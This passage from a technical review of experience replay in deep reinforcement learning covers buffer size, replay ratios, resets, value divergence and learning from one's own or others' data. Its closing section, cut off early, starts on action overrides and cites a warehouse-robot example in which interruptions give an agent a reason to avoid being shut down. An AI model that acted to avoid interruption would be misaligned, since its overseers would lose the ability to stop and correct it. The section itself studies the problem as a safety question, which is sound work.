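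Fedus and colleagues point out that a larger buffer made no material difference to DQN in their study, contrary to Zhang and Sutton's finding that it did harm. The age of the data in updates doesn't explain the disagreement. At one update per step, the oldest transition in a buffer of 100,000 is 100,000 updates old, which is younger than the oldest data in a standard DQN buffer. But Zhang and Sutton's runs lasted less than a million steps, so their largest buffer kept everything since the start of training, whereas a buffer of ten million transitions held only a fraction of what the Atari agents collected. A buffer may be too large when it still holds data from when the agent was much worse, however many updates ago that was. The networks and tasks also differed, and neither study tested which difference mattered.

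If the best buffer size depends on the task, an agent might adjust the size during training. *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) proposed an algorithm that does this and reported consistent improvements.

### Buffer size in studies from 2025 and 2026

One-step learners can also benefit from a buffer of more than a million transitions. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robot hands and humanoids with a version of SAC whose targets contain one stored reward. Performance improved as buffer capacity increased up to ten million transitions. A buffer of 50 million slowed learning because the agent drew recent, high-quality samples less often, but given enough time the agent could reach a slightly higher final level of performance.

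A very large buffer can still hold fairly new data if the agent makes few updates per step. FlashSAC collects experience from 1,024 simulated robots at once and makes only two updates per 1,024 steps. The oldest transition in its buffer of 10 million is about 20,000 updates old, and even in the buffer of 50 million it is less than 100,000 updates old, compared with 250,000 in a standard DQN buffer for Atari.

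To measure what the mixture of policies adds, Kim and colleagues also compared the million transitions in the buffer after training on a robot-hand task with a million new ones from the final policy. The buffer covered a much wider range of finger movements and object positions. They argue that a large buffer preserves rare but important experience that a smaller one would overwrite, and that without that experience a value learner estimates the value of unfamiliar actions less accurately.

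Panahi and colleagues compared buffers of 1,000,000, 100,000 and 20,000 transitions in 12 Atari games, using DoubleDQN with one-step targets. The smaller buffers beat the largest in some games. They then tested a compressed buffer that keeps the latest 10,000 transitions in full and stores older experience as a chain of 10-step transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. With 100,000 entries, it covers about the last 910,000 steps. The agent draws 28 of the 32 items in each batch from the recent part and four from the older part.

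This agent scored slightly higher on average than the agent with a full buffer of a million entries. It did better in six games, worse in five and the same in one. A version with 20,000 entries beat an ordinary buffer of that size but fell a little short of the largest one. An agent can apparently get much of the benefit of a long memory while most of its training data is new. The compressed buffer also uses a training loss that offsets the tendency of old n-step returns to underestimate value. Performance fell without that loss, which suggests that this bias does hurt the agent when n is 10.

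Even so, uncorrected returns over many steps can work well. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested SAC with λ-returns, which are weighted averages of n-step returns of different lengths. They calculated these from replayed segments of 32 to 256 steps without correcting for the age of the data. In about 27,000 training runs across all their agents, with randomly chosen settings, this variant was the best method on the seven tasks with continuous actions, but it did not improve on ordinary SAC on the seven with discrete actions, four of which were simplified Atari games.

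In continuous control, the replay version also outperformed a version that used λ-returns on fresh data only. It still scored higher when both used segments of 32 steps, so longer segments don't explain its lead. Neither longer segments nor more weight on long returns improved the scores. Kleuker and colleagues caution that the replay version also used larger batches and a different update schedule. The comparison therefore shows that replay as a whole helped despite its bias, but not how much the bias hurt performance.

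Other recent studies find different limits:

| Study | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *An Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning Control Strategy for Traction Dual Rectifiers* (2026) | Controlling the power supply of electric trains | Buffers of 10,000 and 100,000 did worst. Performance peaked at one million and stayed about the same at 10 and 100 million. |
| *Decision-Driven Geosteering Under Uncertainty* (2026) | Steering a drill underground | A medium buffer of 50,000 did best. The largest gave the smoothest learning but adapted more slowly. |
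| *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) | Small games with hidden information, such as liar's dice | Raising the capacity to 64 times the size of one round of fresh data did not harm performance. |

The plateau in the train study may have occurred because training ended before the larger buffers were full, in which case they would have held the same data.

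Theory describes the same trade-off for methods that adjust the policy directly. *Variance Reduction Based Experience Replay for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a bound on replay bias that grows with the age of the reused policies, and therefore with buffer size. According to *Policy as Data* (2026), averaging over a longer window of past data makes estimates less noisy but can bias them towards older policies. Neither result gives the best size for a particular task.

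Buffer size may also change an agent in ways its score doesn't show. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained DQN on a brick-breaking game with buffers of between 100 and 1,000,000 transitions. Agents with similar scores differed in how much attention they gave the bricks and in how well they coped when the bricks' appearance was altered. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, a variant that learns the distribution of returns.

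An agent can also keep a large buffer and sample the newer data in it more often. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *WarpSAC* that this helped both when data was scarce and when it was plentiful. But Kang, Hu and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* that favouring new data too strongly effectively shrinks the buffer and can lower the final score.

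## What happens when stored data is replayed more often?

Extra updates on stored experience can help an agent learn from fewer environment steps. But many value learners have collapsed at high replay ratios, mainly because they trained too long on too little data before collecting more. The gap between the current policy and the old policies that produced the stored data also contributes.

A higher ratio means less experience if the number of updates stays the same, and more computation if the number of steps does:

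| | Environment steps | Gradient updates |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ratio 10, same number of updates | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Ratio 10, same number of steps | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Fedus and colleagues compared agents with equal numbers of updates, so their agents with higher replay ratios also had less experience. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) instead kept the number of environment steps constant. They call the change in performance as the ratio varies "replay ratio scaling".

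A higher replay ratio makes the data in a full buffer older, measured in updates. BRO, a robot-control algorithm, has a ratio of 10, while FastTD3, which trains on many simulations in parallel, has a ratio of 1/64. If their buffers were the same size, the oldest transition in BRO's buffer would be 640 times as many updates old as the oldest in FastTD3's.

A buffer as long as the training run never discards the first policy's data. Early transitions then get far more replay than late ones, because they are available for longer and at first have little competition. Under uniform sampling, the average number of times the learner has drawn a transition from step t by the time it reaches step T is about

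V ln(T/t),

where V is the replay volume. At a ratio of 1 with batches of 256, V is 256. Over a million steps, the learner draws a transition from step 10,000 about 1,180 times, one from step 500,000 about 177 times, and one from step 900,000 only 27 times. A ratio of 32 multiplies all three numbers by 32.

### Overfitting to early data

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) attribute failures at high replay ratios to this early data. They describe a "primacy bias", in which an agent overfits its first experiences and then learns poorly from later ones. An agent that behaves badly also collects worse data, which compounds the problem.

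In an extreme test of the effect, a SAC agent collected 100 transitions in a task where a simulated four-legged robot has to run. The agent then made 100,000 updates on those transitions before resuming normal training at one update per step. It still hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions.

Their remedy was to re-initialise the agent's networks every 200,000 steps and keep the buffer. They tested this on ten simulated control tasks with ten runs each. Every agent took a million steps, and the best possible score in each task is 1,000. The table gives the mean of the middle half of the scores:

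| Replay ratio | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

The agent got steadily worse as the replay ratio rose without resets, but with them it improved up to a ratio of 32, although the difference between 9 and 32 is well within the noise. Resets seem to have hurt performance at a ratio of 1, possibly because the agent had only 200,000 updates to relearn the task after each reset, compared with 6.4 million at a ratio of 32.

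Resets also helped in Atari games with only 100,000 steps of experience. Across 26 games, they raised the SPR agent's score from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. At four updates per step, resets improved the score by more than 40 percent.

In a further experiment, the researchers took the buffer of a SAC agent that had failed at nine updates per step and gave it to a newly initialised copy of the same agent. The copy learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it. Similarly, an agent that learned from images made no progress on a balancing task even though about 2 percent of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal.

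D'Oro and colleagues tied resets to the number of updates, so agents with higher ratios reset more often. nnabla-rl, a software library that includes their version of SAC, resets every 2.56 million updates by default, which is every 80,000 steps at a ratio of 32 and every 20,000 at 128. With resets, D'Oro and colleagues trained agents with ten times as many updates as usual and significantly improved the agents' performance in Atari games and simulated control.

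One explanation for the need for resets is that a network becomes worse at learning and generalising the more it is updated. A high ratio of updates to new data uses up its ability to learn before the agent has gathered enough data. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) links this loss to units that have almost stopped responding to any input. Its method, ReDo, re-initialises only those units. On Atari games, ReDo did better than weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and periodic resets of a single layer. In two simulated robot tasks, performance dropped with resets or weight decay but not with ReDo.

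Resets also have drawbacks. Performance collapses briefly after each one, which may be unacceptable on a real robot, and the agent needs the stored data to recover. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

### Value estimates that grow without limit

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) found that an agent updated many times on its early data valued even that data incorrectly, which overfitting alone would not explain. In the experiment, a SAC agent collected 1,000 random transitions in a task where it has to spin an object with a finger, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates before continuing as usual.

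Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The value estimates for stored actions began at a reasonable level and then diverged to extreme values. More updates on the initial data led to larger estimates and a longer delay before the agent learned anything. Many runs eventually recovered, unlike the agent in Nikishin and colleagues' experiment, which started with a tenth as much data and faced a different task.

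The trouble probably starts with actions missing from the buffer. SAC's target is roughly r + γQ(s′,a′), where the current policy chooses a′. Training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimated values, so it tends to choose actions that the network overestimates. If the agent never tried such an action in s′, the buffer has no transition that would correct the estimate, and the error enters the target for the previous action.

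In a table, the stored action's estimate would rise until it met its target. In a network, raising that estimate can also raise the untried action's estimate, which the target depends on. Suppose each increase of 1 in the stored action's estimate raises the untried action's estimate by c. The target then rises by γc. If γc is greater than 1, the target rises faster than the stored action's estimate, and both grow without limit. New experience could stop this growth, but at a high replay ratio the learner makes many more updates before any arrives.

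Hussing and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a penalty that kept the policy close to the stored actions during the initial updates. Divergence fell sharply but didn't disappear. They suspect that the optimiser, Adam, worsens the divergence because its running averages of past gradients can keep pushing the estimates up.

The same thing happens in ordinary training. In five runs of a simulated humanoid running task, with 32 updates per step, the estimates diverged at different times and not only near the start. Hussing and colleagues therefore think that the data's coverage of possible states and actions matters, rather than the amount of data.

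They then changed the network to divide the second-to-last layer's output vector by its length, so only the last layer sets the scale of the values. The value estimates then stayed reasonable even through 100,000 initial updates, and the agent began learning immediately afterwards. On 15 control tasks, the modified agent also did better than ordinary SAC without resets at ratios of 8 and 32. At a ratio of 8, its average score was comparable to that of SAC with resets at a ratio of 32, which uses four times as many updates.

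Divergence doesn't explain everything, since the modified agent scored slightly lower at 32 updates per step than at 8, and resetting its networks still helped. Resets did nothing for ordinary SAC on a set of difficult tasks with a simulated dog, where it performed no better than a random policy. The modified network did very well on those tasks with a single update per step. A reset seems to help only if the agent has already found some reward, because otherwise the buffer holds little worth relearning.

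These results partly contradict the overfitting explanation, which *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li et al., 2023) also supports. Li and colleagues measured the learner's error on transitions held back from training, and found that choosing among training methods to reduce this error worked well across many control tasks. But Hussing and colleagues found very large errors on the training data itself, which overfitting wouldn't produce.

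### Actions missing from old data

The policies in the buffer appear explicitly in an analysis by Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*. They consider a learner whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features, and data from n old policies. Learning is certain to be stable if the matrix on the left below is positive definite, which roughly means that each update pulls errors back towards zero:

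Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠ) = Σ Dᵢ(I − γPΠᵢ) + γ Σ DᵢP(Πᵢ − Π).

Here Dᵢ records how often old policy i visited each state and took each action, Πᵢ is that old policy, Π is the target policy, P contains the environment's transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. The last sum is zero if every old policy matches the target policy, but it can make learning unstable if they differ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a network that generalises well can still learn from very different policies.

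Voelcker and colleagues tested how well a real network generalises by training TD3 on a task where a simulated dog has to walk. They held back 5 percent of the transitions for testing. They also reset the simulator to the held-back states and ran the current policy's action in each to see the actual outcome. The learner's error was higher on the held-back transitions than on its training data, and higher still on the current policy's actions. This gap was already present at one update per step, and overestimation grew as they raised the number of updates per step to 8 and 16.

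MAD-TD trains a model of the environment to predict what would happen if the current policy acted in stored states. These predictions replace 5 percent of the transitions in each batch. With them, performance in the dog tasks improved or held steady as stored data was replayed more often, whereas without them it stagnated or fell. The benefit almost disappeared when the model generated transitions for random actions instead, so the learner needed information about its current policy's actions, not just extra data.

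### Separating old data from repeated updates

Repeated updates reduce the network's ability to learn, and the age of the data can't by itself explain most of the failures. At a replay ratio of 32, Nikishin and colleagues' agents scored more than twice as high with resets as without them, although the data was equally old in both cases. After a reset, every transition in the buffer comes from a policy unrelated to the new network's, yet the agent still learns quickly from that data.

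Value divergence needs both causes. It starts when the policy prefers actions that are missing from the buffer, and repeated updates then amplify the error. In Hussing and colleagues' experiment, the initial data covered only 1,000 steps, but by the end of the extra updates it was up to 100,000 updates old, and the policy had moved far enough from it to do damage. The problem of untested actions that Voelcker and colleagues measured comes most clearly from old data, since the gap exists even at a low ratio and the remedy works by supplying the current policy's actions.

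Voelcker and colleagues also found that resets barely helped MAD-TD and saw no sign of a primacy bias in it. This suggests that much of the benefit of resets in these tasks comes from correcting poor value estimates. But even their comparison agent without predicted data trained part of its network on the model's predictions, which is known to stabilise learning. Only the value and policy updates became more frequent. The result may therefore not carry over to agents whose whole network trains at a high ratio.

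Kang and colleagues still hold that agents with high replay ratios overfit early data by repeatedly replaying it. The two views are compatible if the amount of overfitting depends on the network and the task.

### Choosing a ratio

More stable networks have since made high ratios easier to use. *SimBa* (2024) describes a network design that let SAC improve steadily as the ratio rose from 2 to 16, even without resets. Adding a reset every 500,000 updates improved it further. At a ratio of 8, the version with resets outperformed BRO, the method from *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024), at a ratio of 10. Without resets, BRO learned nothing useful at any ratio in the same comparison.

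More replay doesn't always help, even with recent safeguards. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports that on four Atari games with limited experience, performance first rose with the replay ratio and then fell. In some games, a ratio of 8 hurt performance, and the best ratio was lower in Breakout than in the other games. The method checks for abnormal network activity and resets the affected parameters only at intervals, so at a high ratio the problem can become severe between checks.

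Where training is stable, the choice of ratio depends on how much time and money steps and updates take. Up to a point, an agent that makes more updates per step can reach a given score with fewer environment steps. In an invented example, it needs 1,000,000 steps at a ratio of 1 but only 400,000 at a ratio of 4. The higher ratio saves 600,000 steps but adds 600,000 updates, so it is worthwhile only if a step takes more time or money than an update. That is likely on a physical robot and unlikely in a fast simulator. D'Oro (2023) also advises setting the ratio by whether data or computation is cheaper.

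For several algorithms, including SAC and BRO, this trade-off is regular enough to predict from smaller experiments. Researchers can estimate how many steps and how much computation each ratio needs to reach a target score, and extrapolate to larger budgets. The best batch size depends on both the ratio and the network size, and larger networks can use larger batches. A ratio that works badly with one network may therefore suit a larger one.

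### When favouring recent data helps

If the learner can afford only a few updates per step, it matters more which transitions it draws. Korniak and colleagues describe replay by three quantities:

- **Replay volume** is the replay ratio times the batch size, as before.
- **Expected recency** is the average position of a sampled transition in the buffer, where 0 is the oldest and 1 the newest. For uniform sampling it is 0.5.
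- **Sampling entropy** is −Σ p(i) ln p(i), where p(i) is the probability of drawing transition i. It is high when the draws are spread over many transitions and low when they concentrate on a few.

Two samplers can have the same expected recency but different entropy. One might draw only from the newest part of the buffer, while the other draws from all of it with a preference for new data. Korniak and colleagues prefer the latter and use a truncated geometric sampler, in which

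p(i) ∝ 2^(αi/(N − 1)).

Here i counts transitions from the oldest, starting at 0, N is the buffer's capacity, and α sets the strength of the preference. With their default of α = 10, the probability doubles with every tenth of the buffer. In a full buffer, the newest transition is 1,024 times as likely to be drawn as the oldest, half the draws come from the newest tenth, and the expected recency is about 0.86. The preference is weak at first because the formula uses the buffer's capacity rather than the current number of transitions. When the buffer is one-tenth full, the newest transition is only about twice as likely to be drawn as the oldest.

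The truncated geometric sampler has the highest entropy of any sampler with the same expected recency. Uniform sampling from only the newest 288,000 of a million transitions gives the same expected recency, but the truncated geometric sampler's draws are as varied as uniform draws from about 389,000. The truncated geometric sampler also needs little compute, because it gets each index from one random number and a short formula, whereas prioritized replay has to keep updating a priority for every transition.

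To test the effect of replay volume, Korniak and colleagues trained the SimbaV2 algorithm on 13 simulated humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Each run lasted a million steps and the buffer could hold all of them, so no agent ever discarded its first policy's data. In one set of runs they repeatedly halved the replay ratio from 2 to 1/16, and in another they lowered the batch size from 256 to 16. The truncated geometric sampler and uniform sampling did about equally well at high ratios and large batches. The truncated geometric sampler's advantage grew as either setting fell.

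The sampler's advantage was greatest when the stored data was the fewest updates old. A run of a million steps contains only 62,500 updates at a ratio of 1/16, compared with two million at a ratio of 2. The sampler therefore probably helps more by making sure that new experience gets used than by avoiding outdated behaviour. With a full buffer of a million transitions and a replay volume of 16, a new transition waits about 62,500 steps on average for its first draw under uniform sampling, but only about 9,000 under the truncated geometric sampler. At a volume of 512, both waits are short, at about 2,000 steps for uniform sampling and 280 for the geometric sampler. Zhang and Sutton's finding that large buffers delay the use of new discoveries fits this explanation.

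Unequal replay over a whole run does not reliably predict whether a different sampler will help. Korniak and colleagues note that when a buffer holds the entire run, the agent replays early transitions many more times than later ones, but favouring new transitions often brings little benefit.

The effect of entropy was tested on 20 HumanoidBench tasks with BRC, an algorithm that learns many tasks at once. Three samplers had an expected recency of about 0.85. The truncated geometric sampler did best, followed by uniform sampling from the newest 300,000 or so transitions. The third was ERE, an older method that samples from a repeatedly shrinking window of recent data. It did worse than uniform sampling from the full million. Among these three, higher entropy went with better performance. However, matching ERE's recency to the others required a setting that took many of its samples from a very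 small window. With settings tuned for performance, ERE was competitive on the same tasks.

The gains in three larger comparisons don't follow replay volume as neatly as the sweep did:

| Algorithm and tasks | Replay ratio | Batch size | Replay volume | Gain over uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastTD3, 29 humanoid tasks | 1/64 | 32,768 | 512 | 14.1% |
| BRC, 20 humanoid tasks | 1/10 | 1,024 | 102 | 12.9% |
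| SimbaV2, 20 control tasks | 2 | 256 | 512 | 1.2% |

Korniak and colleagues count FastTD3 as a case of low replay volume because it makes few updates per step. But by their own definition, its very large batches give it the same volume as SimbaV2, where the sampler made almost no difference. When they varied replay volume within one algorithm, it predicted the gain from the sampler, but it doesn't explain why the gain differs between FastTD3 and SimbaV2. The number of updates per step may matter separately from the number of transitions in each update, or other differences between the algorithms may be the cause.

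All of these tasks involve continuous control. Korniak and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for agents that choose among a few discrete actions, as DQN does in Atari games.

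## Does it matter that the old data came from the learner itself?

When two identical value learners train on the same data but only one chooses the actions, the one that never acts usually does badly while the other does well enough. But a skilled agent that trains only on a frozen record of its own play also soon gets worse, so having produced the data isn't enough. A steady supply of new data from the current policy seems to matter most, because it exposes the learner's current mistakes.

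### Two identical learners, only one of which acts

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) trained two agents side by side to control a simulated hopping robot. Both used the same algorithm, DDPG, and learned from the same buffer, but only one chose the actions that filled it. The other did much worse in every trial. Its value estimates diverged, while those of the acting agent stayed stable.

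They blamed extrapolation error, in which a network assigns false values to actions that rarely or never appear in the data for a given state. Such errors probably also trigger the value divergence at high replay ratios. Even if an action appears, there may be too few examples to capture the environment's randomness. Training also weights each action by how common it is in the data, which may be very different from how often the current policy would choose it.

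Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) made the comparison stricter in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a setup they called tandem learning. Two DoubleDQN agents started with different random weights, then trained on identical batches in the same order. The active agent generated all the data, and the passive agent played only in tests.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two greedy policies disagreed in more than 75 percent of states on average. Two random policies would disagree in 67 percent of states in a game with three actions and in 94 percent in a game with 18. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some action values, and the errors grew during training.

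The two networks tended to agree on the value of the action that the active agent preferred. Their values for the other actions, which seldom appeared in the data, were less closely related.

### Testing the possible causes

To test the role of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent targets computed entirely from the active agent's networks. The overestimation disappeared, but the passive agent still learned effectively only in the easiest games. Bootstrapping seems to amplify the problem without being its main cause.

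When the active agent acted more randomly, with a higher ε, the data contained more examples of actions it didn't prefer, and the passive agent's score rose considerably as a share of the active agent's. Sticky actions had no substantial effect, since randomness in the game doesn't add new kinds of choices to the data. A larger buffer mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.

Several tests changed how the passive network learned:

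| Change | Effect on the passive agent |
|---|---|
| More updates on the same data | Did worse |
| Adam as the optimiser for both agents | Both improved, but the gap remained |
| Copying the active network's values for all actions | Much smaller gap, and none in some games |
| Sharing the active network's early layers | Did better the more layers it shared |
| Training only the last layer | Matched the active agent |

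So too little training alone doesn't explain the passive agent's weaker results. It did best when it had little freedom to form its own value estimates for rarely tried actions. The effect of network shape is less clear. According to the paper's main text, the gap in a simple balancing task is smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones, but the appendix gives the opposite trends.

*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that the passive network's internal features also collapsed to a lower rank than the other network's, meaning that they varied in fewer independent directions. This happened with each of two optimisers.

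A network with a small average error can still choose the wrong action, as an invented example shows. Suppose the data contains 10,000 visits to a state with four actions, from an agent that took its preferred action except for the 1 percent of the time when it acted at random. Each of the other three actions appears about 25 times. The preferred action is worth 10 and "right" is worth 8, but the passive network estimates "right" at 10.5 and the other actions correctly. Its mean squared error over the data is only 0.0025 × 2.5² ≈ 0.016, yet its greedy policy always chooses "right".

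### Training a good agent on its own past play

In the "forked" experiments, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally for a while and then made a copy with the same weights. They froze the original and trained only the copy further. At the start, the copy's policy was the same as the one that generated its data.

| Data the copy trained on | Result |
|---|---|
| New play by the frozen policy | Rapid decline in all but the easiest games |
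| The buffer as it stood at the fork | Slower decline, but a similar collapse |
| Play by an original that kept training but returned to its weights at the fork every million steps | Better than with the frozen policy, but no clear advantage over the frozen buffer |

The frozen buffer contained play by many versions of the agent, so it probably included more examples of actions the latest version wouldn't choose. This variety slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The copy also kept more of its skill when the frozen policy acted more randomly.

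The researchers checked whether Q-learning was at fault by having the copy estimate the value of the frozen policy instead. One version used Sarsa targets, and another learned directly from observed returns, without bootstrapping. The error on the data was small, but the copy's play still collapsed when it acted on the estimates. A newly initialised network that learned from the returns never played better than chance. As in the invented example, the estimates were accurate for common actions and sometimes much too high for rare ones.

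Schaul and colleagues suggest that policy churn explains part of this instability, because a single update can change the preferred action in many states.

### How acting on an error can correct it

If an agent overrates an action, it will probably take that action and observe what happens. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that this corrects the estimate, whereas a learner with a fixed dataset can't collect the evidence it needs. In the invented example, an agent that wrongly prefers "right" would choose it about 9,925 times in its next 10,000 visits, compared with 25 times in the old data. An agent is less likely to try an action it underrates, so it has to explore to discover that mistake.

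On this reading, a replay buffer works because new data keeps arriving. The old data can be very useful, but it can't test every error the learner will make later. This reading also fits the success of resets at high replay ratios, since a reset agent soon adds data of its own.

New data doesn't always correct an error, however. In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this correction "corrective feedback" and show how bootstrapping can prevent it. Suppose the agent often visits one state, but the target there depends on a wrong estimate for a later state that it rarely visits. More visits to the first state then only bring its estimated value closer to a wrong target.

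They illustrate this with a small tree of seven states, with all the rewards at the ends of the branches. The agent passes through the root in every episode but reaches each end less often, so the errors at the ends last longest and spread back up the tree. Because the value estimates share a network, updates towards wrong targets can also make correct estimates less accurate.

Kumar and colleagues prove that in some problems with 2ᴴ states, the number of update rounds Q-learning needs grows at least in proportion to γ⁻ᴴ. This bound holds whether the data come from the latest policy or from a mixture of all past policies, even though the learner has every transition available and can represent the correct values almost perfectly.

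### How much of its own data a learner needs

Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and fill its own buffer, then trained it on batches that mixed data from both agents' buffers. When 10 to 20 percent of the training data was its own, the gap shrank substantially, and when half was, the gap disappeared.

A later test, in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024), was less encouraging. Two agents shared one buffer and trained on the same batches, with the passive agent playing 10 percent of the episodes. The passive agent still did clearly worse than the active agent across 55 Atari games. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier result, since a substantial improvement can leave a gap. The passive agent in the earlier design also had a whole buffer of its own play to draw from, while here its own play made up only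 about a tenth of the shared buffer.

Lin and colleagues studied groups of agents that pool their experience to explore more widely. In a group of ten, each agent produces a tenth of the data, and in most of the Atari games the members did worse than an agent trained alone. Larger buffers reduced this loss in two of four simulated robot tasks but generally not in the four Atari games tested. The members still outperformed the passive agent in the two-agent test, even though their data came from more policies than the passive agent's. Lin and colleagues think the members did better because a varied group covers more states and actions.

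*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi et al., 2025) found a similar need for self-generated data in DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and trains its policy on sequences the model predicts. Across 31 tasks, agents that learned only from another agent's data often did worse than the agent that collected it.

One of their tasks, steering a point through a maze, shows what goes wrong. The final active agent passed through places that typically appeared 650 times in the buffer, while the tandem agent passed through places that typically appeared only 37 times. The model's predictions were poor in those less familiar places, which led the tandem agent to take bad actions that moved it into even less familiar ones.

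Chen and colleagues then gave a second kind of offline agent the active agent's entire final buffer from the start. This agent recovered the active agent's performance with an extra 10 percent of self-generated data. They got similar results with an average of 5.7 percent when the agent collected data only if the model's error was much higher on the agent's own play than on stored play. The agent still had to play regular test episodes to measure that error.

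The early part of the buffer was also useful. The offline agent did worse when it trained only on the second half, which the researchers treated as expert data, than when it trained on the full buffer. The later policies played better, but their data covered fewer of the situations an imperfect copy might get into.

### Why learning from a full training history can succeed

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) got much better results without any self-generated data in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They saved all 50 million transitions from each DQN training run on 60 Atari games, then trained new agents on these records alone. The new agents made five times as many updates as the original DQN. The table shows their scores as a percentage of the fully trained DQN's score.

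| Offline agent | Median score | Games in which it beat the original DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Original DQN algorithm | 83.4% | 17 |
| DQN with Adam | 111.9% | 41 |
| QR-DQN | 118.9% | 45 |
| REM | 123.8% | 49 |

REM, their own method, trains on random weighted averages of many value estimates. All four agents used one-step targets, so they succeeded without the n-step returns that helped Fedus and colleagues' offline agents.

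Ostrovski and colleagues suspect the main difference is the amount of data. At any moment, their passive agent could sample only from the latest million transitions, while Agarwal and colleagues' agents could sample from the whole history. Agarwal and colleagues credit the size of the data, its diversity, and the choice of algorithm.

Their tests on five games suggest that both the size and the diversity of the data matter. When trained on a random tenth of the data, QR-DQN and REM still roughly matched the original DQN in most of the games, but with 1 percent they did far worse. A tenth is only about five times the size of a standard buffer, but it covers every stage of training. By contrast, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) used Atari data from a single policy, and existing algorithms did worse than both that policy and an ordinary DQN.

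The conflict with the tandem results is also smaller than it looks. The offline agent most like the tandem agents, the original DQN, beat its source in only 17 of 60 games. Agarwal and colleagues also report each agent's best performance during training, found by testing it in the game. They note that performance starts to fall after enough updates, and the forked experiments measure this later decline. A large and varied history can therefore produce a strong policy, but someone may still need to test the agent in the game to know when to stop training.

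### Replaying a language model's training run

Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied a similar question about language models in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved the answers that a model gave during reinforcement learning and used them to train a fresh copy of the starting model. This training directly makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their question and less likely if they score below it, without using action values or bootstrapping.

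The main run had 1,000 steps, with 4,096 answers to mathematics problems at each. Sheng and colleagues first repeated the original updates on a copy of the model, using the saved answers with the same rewards and in the same order. The copy would have followed the original exactly if the computation were repeatable, but its accuracy on a mathematics test rose at first and then fell to nearly zero by step 100. Importance sampling, which reweights the data by how likely the copy is to produce it compared with the original, kept the copy close to the original until about step 600, when its accuracy dropped sharply.

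Their explanation concerns the subtraction of the average score. For one question, let π be the original model at that step, π̂ the copy, p the original's chance of a correct answer, and π⁺ the distribution of its correct answers. Apart from a weight that depends on the question, the update tries to increase

p [KL(π ‖ π̂) − KL(π⁺ ‖ π̂)].

KL measures how far the copy's distribution is from the other distribution and is zero when they match. The second term pulls the copy towards correct answers, but the first pushes it away from the original model. This push is zero while the two models are identical. Once small numerical differences separate them, the push can widen the gap with every update.

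The remedy was to train the copy to imitate all the saved answers, right or wrong, without using the rewards. This reduces KL(π ‖ π̂), which the faulty push increases. With one update per batch in the original order, the copy followed the original's whole learning curve, with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four tests. It could improve without rewards because the saved answers got better as the original model learned.

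The order of the batches strongly affected the copy's accuracy. When the copy trained on them in reverse, its accuracy on one test rose from about 57 to 70 percent within 100 updates, then fell back to 57 percent as it reached the answers from early training. Shuffling the batches gave a result in between. A copy that imitates data from several versions at once can at best match their average. A replay buffer also mixes versions, and Agarwal and colleagues found that plain imitation worked poorly on DQN's varied history.

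Repeating the original updates sometimes works. When Sheng and colleagues trained an image classifier with the same method, a copy that replayed the classifier's saved guesses and rewards ended within 0.6 percentage points of the original.

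## Does a value learner trained by replay take account of overridden actions?

In an action override, a supervisor replaces the action the agent chose with another. One-step Q-learning ends up ignoring overrides, and replay should not change this if the buffer records the actions that actually reached the environment. Learners that use later actions from the buffer in their targets, such as replayed Sarsa and n-step Q-learning, take account of overrides, including old ones. The proofs cover agents that keep their values in a table, and most of the experiments use very small worlds.

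### Acting as if no interruption will come

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, begin with the example of a warehouse robot. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which matters more to its owners. But half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down outside and carry it back in, so it gets no reward. This gives the robot more reason to stay indoors, although nobody meant the interruptions to be part of its task.

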